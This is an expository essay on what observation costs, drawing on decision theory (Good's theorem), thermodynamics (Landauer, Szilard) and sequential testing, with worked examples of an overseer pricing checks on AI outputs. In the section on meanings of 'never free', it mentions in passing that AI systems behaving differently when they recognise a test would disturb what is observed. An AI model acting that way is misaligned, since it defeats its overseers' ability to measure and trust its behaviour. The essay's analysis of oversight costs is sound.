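# The cost of observation in learning systems, from active learning to AI oversight

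## What it means for an observation to cost something

A learner is any person or system that improves its beliefs or behaviour by taking in information, such as a statistician estimating a rate, a robot finding its way around a warehouse, or a neural network in training. An overseer is the person or system responsible for judging whether an AI system's behaviour is acceptable. Both rely on observation, which is any act of obtaining a signal that depends on the state of something else. Examples include reading a thermometer, paying a radiologist to say whether a scan shows a tumour, and reading code that a language model wrote. The observation cost is whatever the learner or overseer gives up to obtain and use the signal.

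Versions of the claim that observation always costs something appear in physics, statistics, economics, learning theory and, more recently, research on how people can supervise AI systems. The claim has no founding text. Some versions hold everywhere, as far as anyone knows, while others take something true of most observations and make the doubtful claim that it is true of all of them. The differences matter in practice because the cost of observing affects how much a learner should find out before acting and how much an overseer can honestly claim to have checked.

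### Agents for whom observations simply arrive

Much of the theory of learning agents starts from models in which the cost of observation hardly comes up. The purest example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed as a mathematical definition of optimal intelligent behaviour. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines (abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes) connected by two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, consisting of an observation and a reward. The agent reads the percept, and the next cycle begins. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

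AIXI receives a percept every cycle at no cost. Hutter also assumes unlimited computation, so processing the percept costs nothing either, and he says the model's major drawback is that no computer could run it. A designer can still make some observations costly by choosing an environment in which certain actions, such as commissioning a test, reduce the reward. AIXI would then weigh the lost reward against what it might learn, but receiving, storing and reasoning about each percept would still cost nothing.

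In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast this kind of agent with one that is part of the world it acts on. Their character Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. They call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic". Another character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. An embedded agent like her has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to the things around it.

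Demski and Garrabrant draw four research problems from this: decision theory, world-models, delegation to more capable successors, and conflict among an agent's own subsystems. The cost of observation is not one of the four, but it is easy to infer. If an agent's sensors, memory and reasoning are part of the same world as everything else, running them uses some of that world's resources. An agent smaller than its environment cannot store everything it might see, so keeping one record can mean giving up another.

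Embedding an agent in its environment in one respect does not automatically add costs to the model. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and note that a real general intelligence would presumably need to be aware that its computations are subject to the laws of physics. Of the attempted repairs they review, they praise reflective AIXI most. It can reason about environments as hard to compute as itself, which the original cannot do, but it is still computationally unbounded, which they consider a serious limitation. AIXI shares its clean split between agent and world with much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes clean separation and well-defined channels as the typical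 assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning, and *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) observes that traditional reinforcement learning does not constrain the agent relative to its environment.

### Good's theorem

The standard answer to how many observations an agent should make when they are free comes from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. The note responds to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. On one view, a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, so a horse's chance of winning given one fact about the race is just as correct as its chance given twenty facts. The puzzle is why a gambler should then prefer to bet using the chance based on twenty facts.

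Good answered in terms of decisions. He considered a person whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, who updates them by Bayes' rule, and who chooses whatever has the highest expected utility (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability). Making a free observation before she chooses never lowers her expected utility, and it raises it if some possible result would change her choice for the better. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson reached the result before Good, in 1931, as did the statistician L. J. Savage in 1954 and Frank Ramsey in a note from the 1920s, later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

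The proof rests on one comparison. Without looking, the decision maker picks a single act and takes it whatever the result would have been. If she looks, she can pick the best act for each result separately. One of the plans open to her after looking is to take the original act regardless. That plan has exactly the expected utility of not looking, because her updated beliefs, weighted by the chance of each result, average back to the beliefs she started with. The best plan after looking is therefore at least as good. In symbols, write g(k, a) for the probability of result k times the expected utility of act a given that result. Then

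Σₖ maxₐ g(k, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ g(k, a)

The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two differ only in the order of the operations. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total net income. If it can set a different tax regime in each American state, it can do at least as well as if it had to apply a single regime everywhere, because it can still choose the same regime for all fifty.

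The guarantee covers only expected value. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives a case in which true evidence leads to a worse outcome. Someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. She then learns that it is either sunny or windy, which raises the average for going out to 10. She goes out, but it is windy, so she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had without the evidence. Looking was still a good bet. If she had known beforehand that she would learn whether it was raining, looking first would have averaged about 9.3, compared with 8 for staying in.

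Several assumptions carry the proof, and each one fails somewhere.

The observation must be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to exclude any cost in money, time or opportunity.

Observation must also leave the relevant parts of the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates the failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who would rather not find out first who the villain is, since knowing would spoil the novel. The information is accurate and costs nothing to get, but it changes the value of one of the options. Similar problems arise in games against other players. The theorem assumes that acts do not change the probabilities of the states they depend on, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that extra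 information can lower expected utility when this assumption fails.

The decision maker must also update by Bayes' rule, choose the best act afterwards, and know in advance that she will do both. Skyrms's example of failure is a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act available. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, where an observation shifts probabilities without making any proposition certain.

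Pettigrew's careful statement adds a condition that informal versions often omit. The propositions the observer might learn must be true, and exactly one of them must hold in each possible state of the world. Ahmed and Salow describe a case that violates this condition. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance lets an observer place the hand only to within one position on either side. The observer can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, the observer should decline both bets, because each loses 10 cents on average. Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, two of which are even, so the observer buys the even bet and loses 60 cents. Wherever the hand points, a glance leads the observer to buy the losing bet. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that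 this account of what a person learns from a blurry glance is contested. If it is right, a free look can have negative value even for someone who updates correctly.

When the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent's only reason to stop observing is the cost of observing. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the same inequality for an agent that acts over many steps: adding observations to those it already has cannot reduce their value. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) draws the consequence for people who buy information. A buyer who faces no transaction costs will want to inspect more and more, since they can always decline to buy after inspecting.

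### Value minus cost

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a signal rather than before, with the cost of the signal left out. For an observation E with possible results eₖ,

value of information = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a)

net value = value of information − observation cost

Good's theorem guarantees that the expected value of an observation is never negative before counting its cost, but it doesn't guarantee this once the cost is subtracted. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) makes the same subtraction to decide whether a laboratory should run a follow-up measurement, and notes that the net value of an individual measurement may be negative.

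An overseer must decide whether to deploy an AI system's output or block it. Deploying earns 1 if the output is harmless and loses 20 if it is harmful, while blocking earns 0. If the chance of harm is 10%, deploying unchecked has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so without a check the overseer blocks and gets 0. A perfect check would let her deploy the harmless 90% and block the rest, for an expected payoff of 0.9, so the check is worth 0.9.

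Now suppose the system improves until the chance of harm is 1%. Deploying without a check has an expected payoff of 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so the overseer deploys by default. A perfect check raises the expected payoff to 0.99, so the check is now worth 0.20.

| Chance of harm | Best act without a check | Expected payoff without a check | Expected payoff with a perfect check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
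| 10% | block | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) | either | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1% | deploy | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | deploy | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.02 |

The check is most valuable when the chance of harm is 1 in 21, where the overseer is indifferent between deploying and blocking. Below that point, its value is 20 times the chance of harm, so it shrinks as the system grows more reliable, even though each remaining failure still loses 20. If a check costs 0.3, the overseer should use it when the chance of harm is 10% but not when it is 1%. Over a million outputs at 1%, skipping the checks lets through about 10,000 harmful outputs and loses 200,000, while checking every output would cost 300,000.

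Imperfect checks lose their value sooner as harm becomes rarer. Suppose a check flags 90% of harmful outputs but also 10% of harmless ones. At a 10% chance of harm it is worth 0.61, and at 1% about 0.08. At 0.1% it is worth nothing, because false alarms outnumber true ones by more than a hundred to one, and the overseer does better to deploy even the flagged outputs. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) quotes the maxim that "Information is of value only if it can affect action".

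The example's result depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the overseer knows the chance of harm, which she can only have learned from earlier observations. The second is that the loss stays at 20. If a more capable system failed less often but did a hundred times the damage when it failed, the loss would be 2,000. At a 1% chance of harm, the overseer would then block by default, and a perfect check would be worth 0.99. Whether checking is worthwhile therefore depends on how the chance of failure compares with the size of the loss, not on reliability alone.

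### What an observer can give up

The cost term in the formula covers several quite different things.

- Energy: sensors, memory and processors all draw power.
- Money: a laboratory assay, a specialist's opinion, a licence for a dataset.
- Delay: the decision waits for the result, and sometimes the opportunity passes in the meantime.
- Computation: running another model over an output, or simply working out what a signal implies. AIXI gets this for nothing.
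- Attention: an hour that a reviewer spends on one transcript is an hour she cannot spend on another.
- Risk: some facts come to light only through trying something that may go wrong, as when a robot learns where a ledge is by approaching it or a company learns how a product fails by releasing it to a few users.
- Disturbance: the observation alters the thing observed, like Costello's match.

The costs of an observation must be in the same units as the payoffs before they can be subtracted from the value of information. Money is often easy to convert. Attention is harder, because a team with three qualified reviewers may be unable to hire a fourth this month at any price. The cost of an hour of review is then the value of the best alternative use of that hour. Risk has a probability, so it is counted as an expected loss.

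The formula does not always account for the disturbance an observation causes. If the observation destroys a sample, the overseer can subtract the price of replacing it. But if the observation changes the state that the decision depends on, the value-of-information term itself is wrong, because it assumes that observing leaves that state unchanged.

### Three meanings of "never free"

The claim that observation is never free could mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

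One claim is that every record has a physical cost. An observation can inform a later decision only if it leaves a trace in a memory, a notebook or a nervous system, and physicists have derived a minimum energy for running that process repeatedly. A device that could observe, record, clear its memory and start again indefinitely, with no net use of energy, would refute the claim. This is the best candidate for a claim that holds everywhere, but it is also the least useful to an overseer reading transcripts, because the energy she uses to read them is irrelevant to her work.

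Another reading is that every observation uses something that had another use. Economists call the value of the best forgone use the opportunity cost. A single observation made entirely with resources that had no alternative use would refute the claim. Possible examples are a measurement run on a processor that would otherwise sit idle, or a passenger overhearing the weather forecast in a lift. A defender who replies that the processor wears a little and that the passenger might have been thinking about something else may be right, but if some alternative use can always be found, however slight, the claim becomes empty. It is informative where the resource is scarce and the alternatives are good, as with expert reviewers, and in those cases it doesn't need to hold for every observation.

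The remaining claim is that observing something can sometimes change it. The match example is enough to establish this, though AI systems that behave differently when they recognise a test would be a more consequential instance. Refuting the claim would require showing that no observation ever disturbs anything, which is hopeless. But a single exception refutes the stronger claim that observation always disturbs its object. For example, grading a copy of an answer that a model gave last week does not alter the answer.

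Consulting evidence that has already been collected can still have a cost, as when a company consults its log of every conversation its model had last year. A critic could object that Good's proof concerns going out to get new evidence, whereas the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should take into account all the evidence they have concerns evidence already in hand. Good replied, as Torsell recounts, that evidence in hand is a kind of record and that consulting a record is itself an observation. His theorem therefore justified consulting it, "provided that the cost is negligible".

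The proviso is harmless for a single gambler with a handful of facts about a horse, but it may not be for the company. The objection is right that the money spent on collecting the log is gone whether or not anyone opens it, and should not count against reading it now. But the company still has to keep the log on working storage, and somebody has to read and interpret it. If the log holds a million conversations that each take two minutes to read, reading them all would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 17 years for one person working full time. The company could give the job to another model, which would save human attention but use computation. It would then have to check some of that model's summaries to have grounds for trusting them.

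## The physical cost of making a record

The idea that making a record has a minimum physical cost came from a puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics. One form of the law is that no machine working in a cycle can take heat from its surroundings and turn all of it into work with no other effect. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, that could apparently violate the law by observing individual molecules and sorting them. If the law holds, some step in the demon's work must have a physical cost, and physicists have disagreed for about a century over which step it is.

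### Szilard's engine

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to one molecule in a box, in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature T. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, breaks a version of the cycle into steps much like these:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on one side.
2. It observes which side the molecule is on and stores the answer.
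3. It attaches pulleys so that the partition can move into the empty half.
4. The molecule pushes the partition along and lifts a weight, drawing the energy from the surroundings as heat.
5. The demon removes the pulleys and starts again.

Each cycle yields up to kT ln 2 of work. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts the temperature T into energy at the scale of molecules, and the ln 2 appears because the space open to the molecule doubles. The demon needs the observation to know which way to attach the pulleys. If no other step required work, the engine would break the second law.

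Most accounts, including the review *Information Thermodynamics (2011)*, interpret Szilard as attributing the missing entropy increase to the measurement. (Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, and under the second law the total never falls.) Bennett finds Szilard's paper "tantalizingly ambiguous", because in the detailed mathematics at its end, entropy rises when the demon's memory resets. Léon Brillouin argued for measurement more explicitly in 1951. To see a molecule in a warm box, the demon needs a photon energetic enough to stand out from the background thermal radiation, and producing that photon takes enough energy to cancel the demon's gain.

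### Landauer on erasure, Bennett on measurement

Rolf Landauer's 1961 paper on computers traced the energy requirement to erasing information. A one-bit memory has two possible physical states, 0 and 1, and resetting it puts it in the same standard state whichever one it was in. The microscopic laws of motion never merge two distinct states into one, so the difference between them must move elsewhere, usually into the surroundings as heat. For a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, the minimum heat is kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, which equals the work Szilard's engine extracts in one cycle at the same temperature.

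Bennett argued that measurement does not merge distinct states into one. The memory of Maxwell's demon starts in a standard state and changes to "left" or "right" depending on where the molecule is. Each starting arrangement of molecule and memory leads to a different final arrangement, so an ideal mechanism could run the step backwards, and it could give off as little heat as anyone liked if it ran slowly enough. The same applies to copying data onto a blank register. On this account, measurement has to give off heat only if the new reading overwrites an old one.

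If measurement is reversible, the demon can clear its memory by running the measurement backwards, but only while the memory still matches the molecule's position. By the end of the cycle, the molecule is moving around the whole box and the memory records only where it used to be, so the demon has to merge the two memory states to clear its memory.

The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton tried to avoid the merger by giving the demon separate routines for "left" and "right". Each routine is reversible, and both leave the memory in the same state. Bennett replied that both routines then return to the same first instruction, and that merging two paths is as irreversible as erasing a bit.

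### The bound on the whole cycle

Bennett's account suggests that the cost belongs to erasure. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, showed that its position depends on how the memory is built. They used three quantities:

- H is the Shannon information of the outcomes, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which measures how unpredictable the reading is.
- I is the mutual information, which measures how much the reading reveals about the measured system. It lies between 0 and H, and equals H for an error-free classical measurement.
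- ΔF is the average change in the memory's free energy (energy available to do work) when it goes from its standard state to holding a result.

The work needed for each step then satisfies

W(measure) ≥ −kT(H − I) + ΔF

W(erase) ≥ kT·H − ΔF

W(measure) + W(erase) ≥ kT·I

The last line is the sum of the other two. ΔF drops out because the memory finishes where it started.

Their example is a memory made of a particle in one of two boxes. The left box means 0 and is also the standard state. It takes up a fraction t of the total volume. For an error-free measurement with two equally likely outcomes, and with every step carried out very slowly, their formulas give the following average costs in units of kT ln 2:

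| Share of volume in the left box | Measurement | Erasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9/10 | 1.58 | −0.58 | 1 |

With equal boxes, measuring takes no work and erasing takes the full amount, as Bennett found. If the left box is four times the size of the right one, recording a 1 means squeezing the particle into the smaller box, which takes work during measurement. Resetting lets the particle expand back into the larger box, which offsets the work of merging the two states. A designer can therefore choose when the work is done. The total can't fall below kT·I, though, because a demon can extract at most kT·I more work than the second law would otherwise allow. If the memory took less work than that, the demon could have a net gain of work after every cycle.

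The bound depends on how much the observer learns, which can be less than it writes down. Suppose a sensor reports on a 50:50 question and is right 90% of the time. It provides about 0.53 bits, so the minimum energy for its full cycle is about 0.53 kT ln 2, even though it writes a whole bit. *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation* (Rao, 2025) uses a higher figure, kT(I + H) per round, to set limits on automated laboratories. That figure can't be a universal minimum, because Sagawa and Ueda's model memory can complete an error-free cycle with half that energy.

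An observer could also avoid erasing its memory by writing each result in a fresh space. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that an agent supplied with blank memory can record any number of bits with arbitrarily little heat, provided the blank memory isn't counted as a resource. The paper concludes that it should be counted. A single observation can therefore use arbitrarily little energy when it is made, but the blank memory had to be prepared beforehand, and an observer with limited memory eventually runs out of it.

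### Reading a quantum clock

These bounds describe ideal devices. Wadhia, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Entropic Costs of Extracting Classical Ticks from a Quantum Clock*, measured what two real instruments used. Their clock, cooled to 0.18 K, was a double quantum dot, a pair of tiny neighbouring regions in a semiconductor. The pair could hold a charge on the left, on the right or not at all. A charge that passed through from left to right counted as a forward tick, and one that passed from right to left counted as a backward tick. A voltage across the pair made forward ticks more common but also generated some heat. At the highest voltage, the clockwork produced about 60k of entropy per tick.

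To record the ticks, the team placed a sensor dot beside the pair and read it in two ways. One method passed a direct current through the sensor and measured how the current changed as charges moved in the clock. The other sent a radio signal to the sensor and measured the reflection. The readout produced between about 10⁹k and 10¹¹k of entropy per tick, and the radio method was more efficient.

The readout also made it possible to tell the time with no voltage across the pair. Forward and backward ticks then balanced out, so the net count could not show how long the clock had been running. But the sensor recorded every jump in either direction, and the total number of jumps grew with time. The team then reduced the readout power by lowering the sensor voltage from 0.345 to 0.102 millivolts and by tuning the radio signal away from the frequency at which it worked best. The signal levels for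 the three charge states became harder to tell apart. Below a certain level of dissipation, which differed between these two methods, neither way of estimating the time worked and the clock effectively stopped.

Wadhia and colleagues conclude that reading the ticks is the most important and fundamental thermodynamic cost of keeping time at this scale. In their measurements, it was by far the larger cost in this device. But these figures are for particular instruments, and the two readout methods differed by a factor of about a hundred on the same clock. In Physics World's *Researchers pin down the true cost of precision in quantum clocks*, Wadhia stresses that the team was not looking for the most efficient readout. The theoretical minimum is about 0.7k per bit, so even if each tick took several bits to record, an instrument could use a tiny fraction of the energy without breaking any known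 physical law.

### Finding the object and keeping up with it

Szilard's demon and the clock team both knew which system to observe. Fields (2019) argues in *Some Consequences of the Thermodynamic Cost of System Identification* that physicists usually take this knowledge for granted, although an observer must use energy to acquire it. In his example, Alice must report the number on a particular laptop in a crowded laboratory. She knows that it is black, runs Linux, is labeled "data 3" and has a counter window open. Before she can read the number, she has to search the room for an object that matches this description.

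Fields separates an object's reference properties, which stay fixed and let an observer recognise it, from its pointer properties, which vary and carry the result. Laboratory equipment has far more reference properties than pointer properties. If Alice needs 30 yes-or-no checks to find the laptop and then reads a one-bit answer, she has recorded 31 bits to learn one. If she comes back the next day, she must identify the laptop again. She can make only finitely many checks, each with limited precision, so she can never completely rule out that another object fits the description.

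Fields assumes that each recorded bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy at the moment of recording. If Bennett is right, that is too strong, since Alice need not spend the energy until she clears her memory. The search still takes energy, but she spends it when she erases the 30 answers, which she can do once she has found the laptop. Someone reviewing an AI system's transcripts has a similar task, measured in time rather than joules, if they first have to establish which version of the system produced them.

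Living cells have to keep up with signals that change. Das, Rao and Iyengar (2016), in *A universal lower bound on the free energy cost of molecular measurements*, model a receptor on a cell's surface whose state depends on a chemical signal outside. The signal changes at random and the receptor doesn't disturb it. They prove that

I ≤ c·σ / w

where I is the mutual information between signal and receptor, σ is the rate at which the receptor uses free energy, w is the slowest rate at which the signal switches between states, and c depends only on the signal. If σ is zero, I is zero. A receptor that uses no free energy therefore learns nothing, whatever its design. This fits Bennett's account, because a receptor that follows a changing signal is constantly overwriting its last reading.

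The minimum can be very low. For a signal that flips between two states at equal rates, c is about 11, and it grows steeply for more complicated signals. The paper also considers a cell that uses a series of past receptor states. It argues that the cell's costs must include maintaining the memory as well as acquiring the information, and that omitting the cost of memory leads to the false conclusion that information can come at no cost in entropy.

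### Norton's objections

Earman and Norton's more general complaint is that the information-based arguments are either circular or unsupported. If the demon obeys the second law, it must offset any entropy it removes by increasing entropy elsewhere, and showing this requires no principle about information. If the demon doesn't obey the law, such a principle can't stop it. Bennett concedes much of this but defends Landauer's principle as a useful way of explaining the second law. His concession does little to weaken the claim about records, which requires only that Landauer's principle be true. But the minimum is then a consequence of the second law and no more certain than that law.

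In *Too Good to Be True*, Norton (2026) also objects to the derivation of Landauer's bound. A gas molecule with an even chance of being in either half of a box moves between the halves, but a memory with an even chance of holding 0 or 1 stays in one state, and the probability only describes someone's ignorance of which. Norton argues that Landauer's followers wrongly assign thermodynamic entropy to this ignorance. He derives a different minimum for a reset procedure that works the same way on both states. If the states occupy equal volumes, the minimum is k ln 2 of entropy whatever the probabilities. For a memory that is 99% likely to hold a 0, the usual formula gives only 0.056k, while Norton's gives 0.69k. Norton's minimum is never lower than the usual one, so his correction does not reduce the entropy that making records must create.

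His other objection concerns thermal fluctuations, the constant random motion of anything at molecular scale. A step with almost no driving force is about as likely to reverse as to finish. To make finishing W₂/W₁ times as likely as reversing, the step has to create k ln(W₂/W₁) of entropy. For odds of 1,000 to 1, each step must create about 6.9k, roughly ten times the Landauer minimum for a bit. Norton applies this to measurement too, and argues that fluctuations would make the devices Bennett designed to measure without dissipation fail.

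In *Some Like It Hot*, Jordan and Manikandan (2019) defend Landauer's principle. They cite experiments that agree with it and describe a slow reset that reaches Landauer's bound by using outside work to push the memory into its standard state. Norton replied in the same exchange that the electric field and circuits doing the pushing would fluctuate too. If he is right, no real device reaches the bound, and measurement itself dissipates energy.

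*Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (Kastner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from quantum mechanics. On this view, the molecule in Szilard's box is spread across both halves until the partition confines it to one. Halving the uncertainty in its position doubles the uncertainty in its momentum, and Kastner calculates that this increases entropy by k ln 2 before anyone checks which half the molecule is in. The calculation counts only the spread in momentum, not position, as thermodynamic entropy. This departs from the usual practice, and Kastner defends it at length.

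None of these critics thinks the demon can complete its cycle without dissipating energy, but they disagree about which step dissipates it, why, and whether the minimum is higher than Landauer's.

### How much of "never free" physics supports

Physics supports the claim that an observer that keeps taking readings with a limited memory uses energy in proportion to what it learns, over a full cycle of recording and clearing. The evidence is weaker that each observation uses energy at the moment it happens. Bennett's argument and Sagawa and Ueda's model both allow exceptions to this second claim, and it holds only if Norton or Kastner is right.

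The minimum is also extremely small. Takahashi and Hayashi put the limit at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, so a kilowatt-hour would be enough for roughly 10²⁷ bits. Jordan and Manikandan estimated in 2019 that silicon devices used about a thousand times the minimum energy, in which case a kilowatt-hour would still be enough for roughly 10²⁴ bits. A transcript that takes two minutes to read might contain 500 words, or about 24,000 bits of plain text. Recording and clearing those bits at the Landauer bound would take about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The reader's brain, running at about 20 watts, uses about 2,400 joules in those two minutes, more than 10¹⁹ times as much.

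## When to stop observing, and how information is priced

A reviewer uses little energy to read a transcript, but the two minutes it takes her matter. If every transcript takes about the same time, she has to decide how many to read before reaching a verdict. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out an answer for an observer choosing between two hypotheses. The observer checks after every observation whether she has seen enough, instead of fixing the number in advance.

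### Wald's sequential test

Suppose an AI system fails on either 1% or 5% of tasks. An overseer wants to know which, with about a 5% chance of error either way. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, she keeps a running total called the log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how probable the results so far would be at a 5% failure rate, divided by how probable they would be at 1%. If the tasks are independent, each result adds a fixed amount:

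- A failure is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 5, or 1.609.
- A success is slightly less likely at the higher rate (0.95 against 0.99), so it subtracts 0.0412.

She stops when the total reaches 2.94 and concludes that the rate is 5%, or when it reaches −2.94 and concludes that it is 1%. The threshold is ln(0.95/0.05), or ln 19, which means the results are 19 times as probable at one rate as at the other.

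She concludes that the failure rate is 1% after 72 successes if there are no failures, and each failure raises the number of successes she needs by about 39. She concludes that the rate is 5% if she sees a second failure by the eighth task, a third by the 48th or a fourth by the 88th.

The average length of the test is roughly the average final total divided by the average change per task. If the failure rate is 1%, the total changes by 0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.0412 = −0.0247 per task. It finishes at −2.94 in 95% of cases and 2.94 in the rest, an average of −2.65, so the test takes about 107 tasks. If the failure rate is 5%, the total rises by 0.0413 per task and the test takes about 64. For the same error rates, a fixed sample needs about 170 tasks by the normal approximation, or 181 by an exact binomial calculation, which is higher because failures come in whole numbers.

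Wald's formula assumes that the total always lands exactly on a threshold. Here a single failure raises the total by 1.6, so it often jumps well past the upper threshold. Calculating the average over every possible path gives about 112 tasks when the failure rate is 1% and 79 when it is 5%. The jumps also lower the chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is 5%, to about 3%. Even so, the sequential test needs far fewer tasks on average than the fixed sample.

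Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low has a smaller average sample when the true rate is either of the two being compared. Their result doesn't cover the rates in between. If the true rate is 2.5%, the total doesn't tend to rise or fall, the average sample grows to about 160 tasks, and an unlucky run can go far beyond 181. An overseer with a deadline would have to cap the number of tasks, which raises the chance of error. The calculation also fails if the tasks are not independent, for example if many are variants of the same prompt.

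### How the price sets the thresholds

The 5% error rate was an arbitrary choice. To choose better, the overseer needs the price of an observation, c, and the loss from a wrong verdict, L. Moving the thresholds outwards by a small amount makes errors rarer and the test longer. The best place for them is where the reduction in expected loss just equals the price of the extra observations. If both thresholds are at distance a from zero, she minimises

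L · ε(a) + c · N(a), where ε(a) = 1/(1 + eᵃ)

ε is the chance of error and N is the average number of observations. The table uses Wald's approximation for a case where she starts out thinking the two rates equally likely and both kinds of error carry the same loss. The last column gives how much of her initial one bit of uncertainty the test removes on average.

| Loss from an error, in observations | Chance of error | Average observations | Bits learned |
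|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5% | 86 | 0.71 |
| 8,000 | 0.4% | 175 | 0.96 |
| 80,000 | 0.04% | 252 | 0.995 |

A 5% error rate therefore suits someone for whom an error costs as much as about 800 observations. If observations become ten times cheaper, she should buy about twice as many, and her error rate should fall to less than a tenth of what it was. If an error cost her only as much as ten observations, she would do better to guess.

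In this model the observer decides only when to stop. Zhong (2016) points out that Wald, and Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick in 1949, took every other aspect of the learning process as given. Later economists also let the observer choose the kind of signal, so they needed to define a cost for every possible kind.

### Rational inattention

Christopher Sims proposed the most widely used price in 2003, in a theory called rational inattention. A person reading a long report can skim it, study one table or skip to the end. Sims's agent can choose any signal at all, however detailed or vague, and picks the one that maximises

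expected payoff − λ · I

I is the mutual information between the signal and the state of the world, which is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about that state. Mutual information also appeared in the minimum energy for the demon's full cycle, but its multiplier here, λ, is the price of attention and doesn't depend on temperature.

Bits are a natural unit for this purpose. *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information* (Bloedel and Zhong, 2020) explains that mutual information is approximately the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to describe a signal under the best possible code. If every question takes the same effort, the total effort is proportional to the mutual information.

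The theory has only one free number, λ, so its predictions are strict. If two states are equally likely and the agent earns r for naming the right one, the odds that she is right are e^(r/λ). If she is right 60% of the time for a reward of 5 points, she should be right 96% of the time for 40 points and 99.7% of the time for 70. The cost of information also does not depend on how similar two states are. An agent who has to say whether most of 100 dots are blue should make as many mistakes with 51 blue dots as with 99, provided that every possible number of blue dots was equally likely at the start and the reward is the same.

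### Producing information and processing it

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, argue that Sims's formula suits someone who reads a newspaper but not the newspaper that has to find things out. They start from constant marginal costs. Two independent observations should together cost the sum of their separate costs, and an observation with only a half chance of producing anything should cost half as much. They add that two observations with the same informational content must cost the same, along with a technical condition on continuity. Together these imply a cost of the form

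C = Σ βᵢⱼ · D(i, j)

D(i, j) is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of state i over state j when i is the true state. The coefficient βᵢⱼ measures how hard it is to tell i from j when i is true. Wald's observer accumulates this log-likelihood ratio, and the changes of 0.0247 and 0.0413 per task in the example are the values of D for one observation.

The log-likelihood-ratio cost differs most from Sims's cost when the observer wants to be nearly certain. Between the first and last rows of the table, the number of observations almost triples, and the log-likelihood-ratio cost rises in proportion. The information rises by only about 40%, because a test with a 5% error rate already removes most of the one bit of uncertainty. Pomatto and colleagues give the extreme case of an observer trying to learn which side a coin favors, when the coin lands on that side 80% of the time. Under Sims's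 cost, watching infinitely many flips costs only about 3.6 times as much as watching one.

The cost can also depend on how similar two states are. For quantities on a scale, they propose making βᵢⱼ inversely proportional to the squared distance between i and j, so close values cost more to tell apart. Finding out whether a country's GDP per person is an even number of dollars then costs about 6,700 times as much as finding out whether it is above $50,000. Under Sims's cost, the two questions cost the same if every value between $20,000 and $80,000 is equally likely. Equal costs are plausible for someone reading the figure off a page, but not for the statisticians who have to measure it. The coefficients can also depend on which of the two states is true, so finding one black swan can cost less than establishing that there are none.

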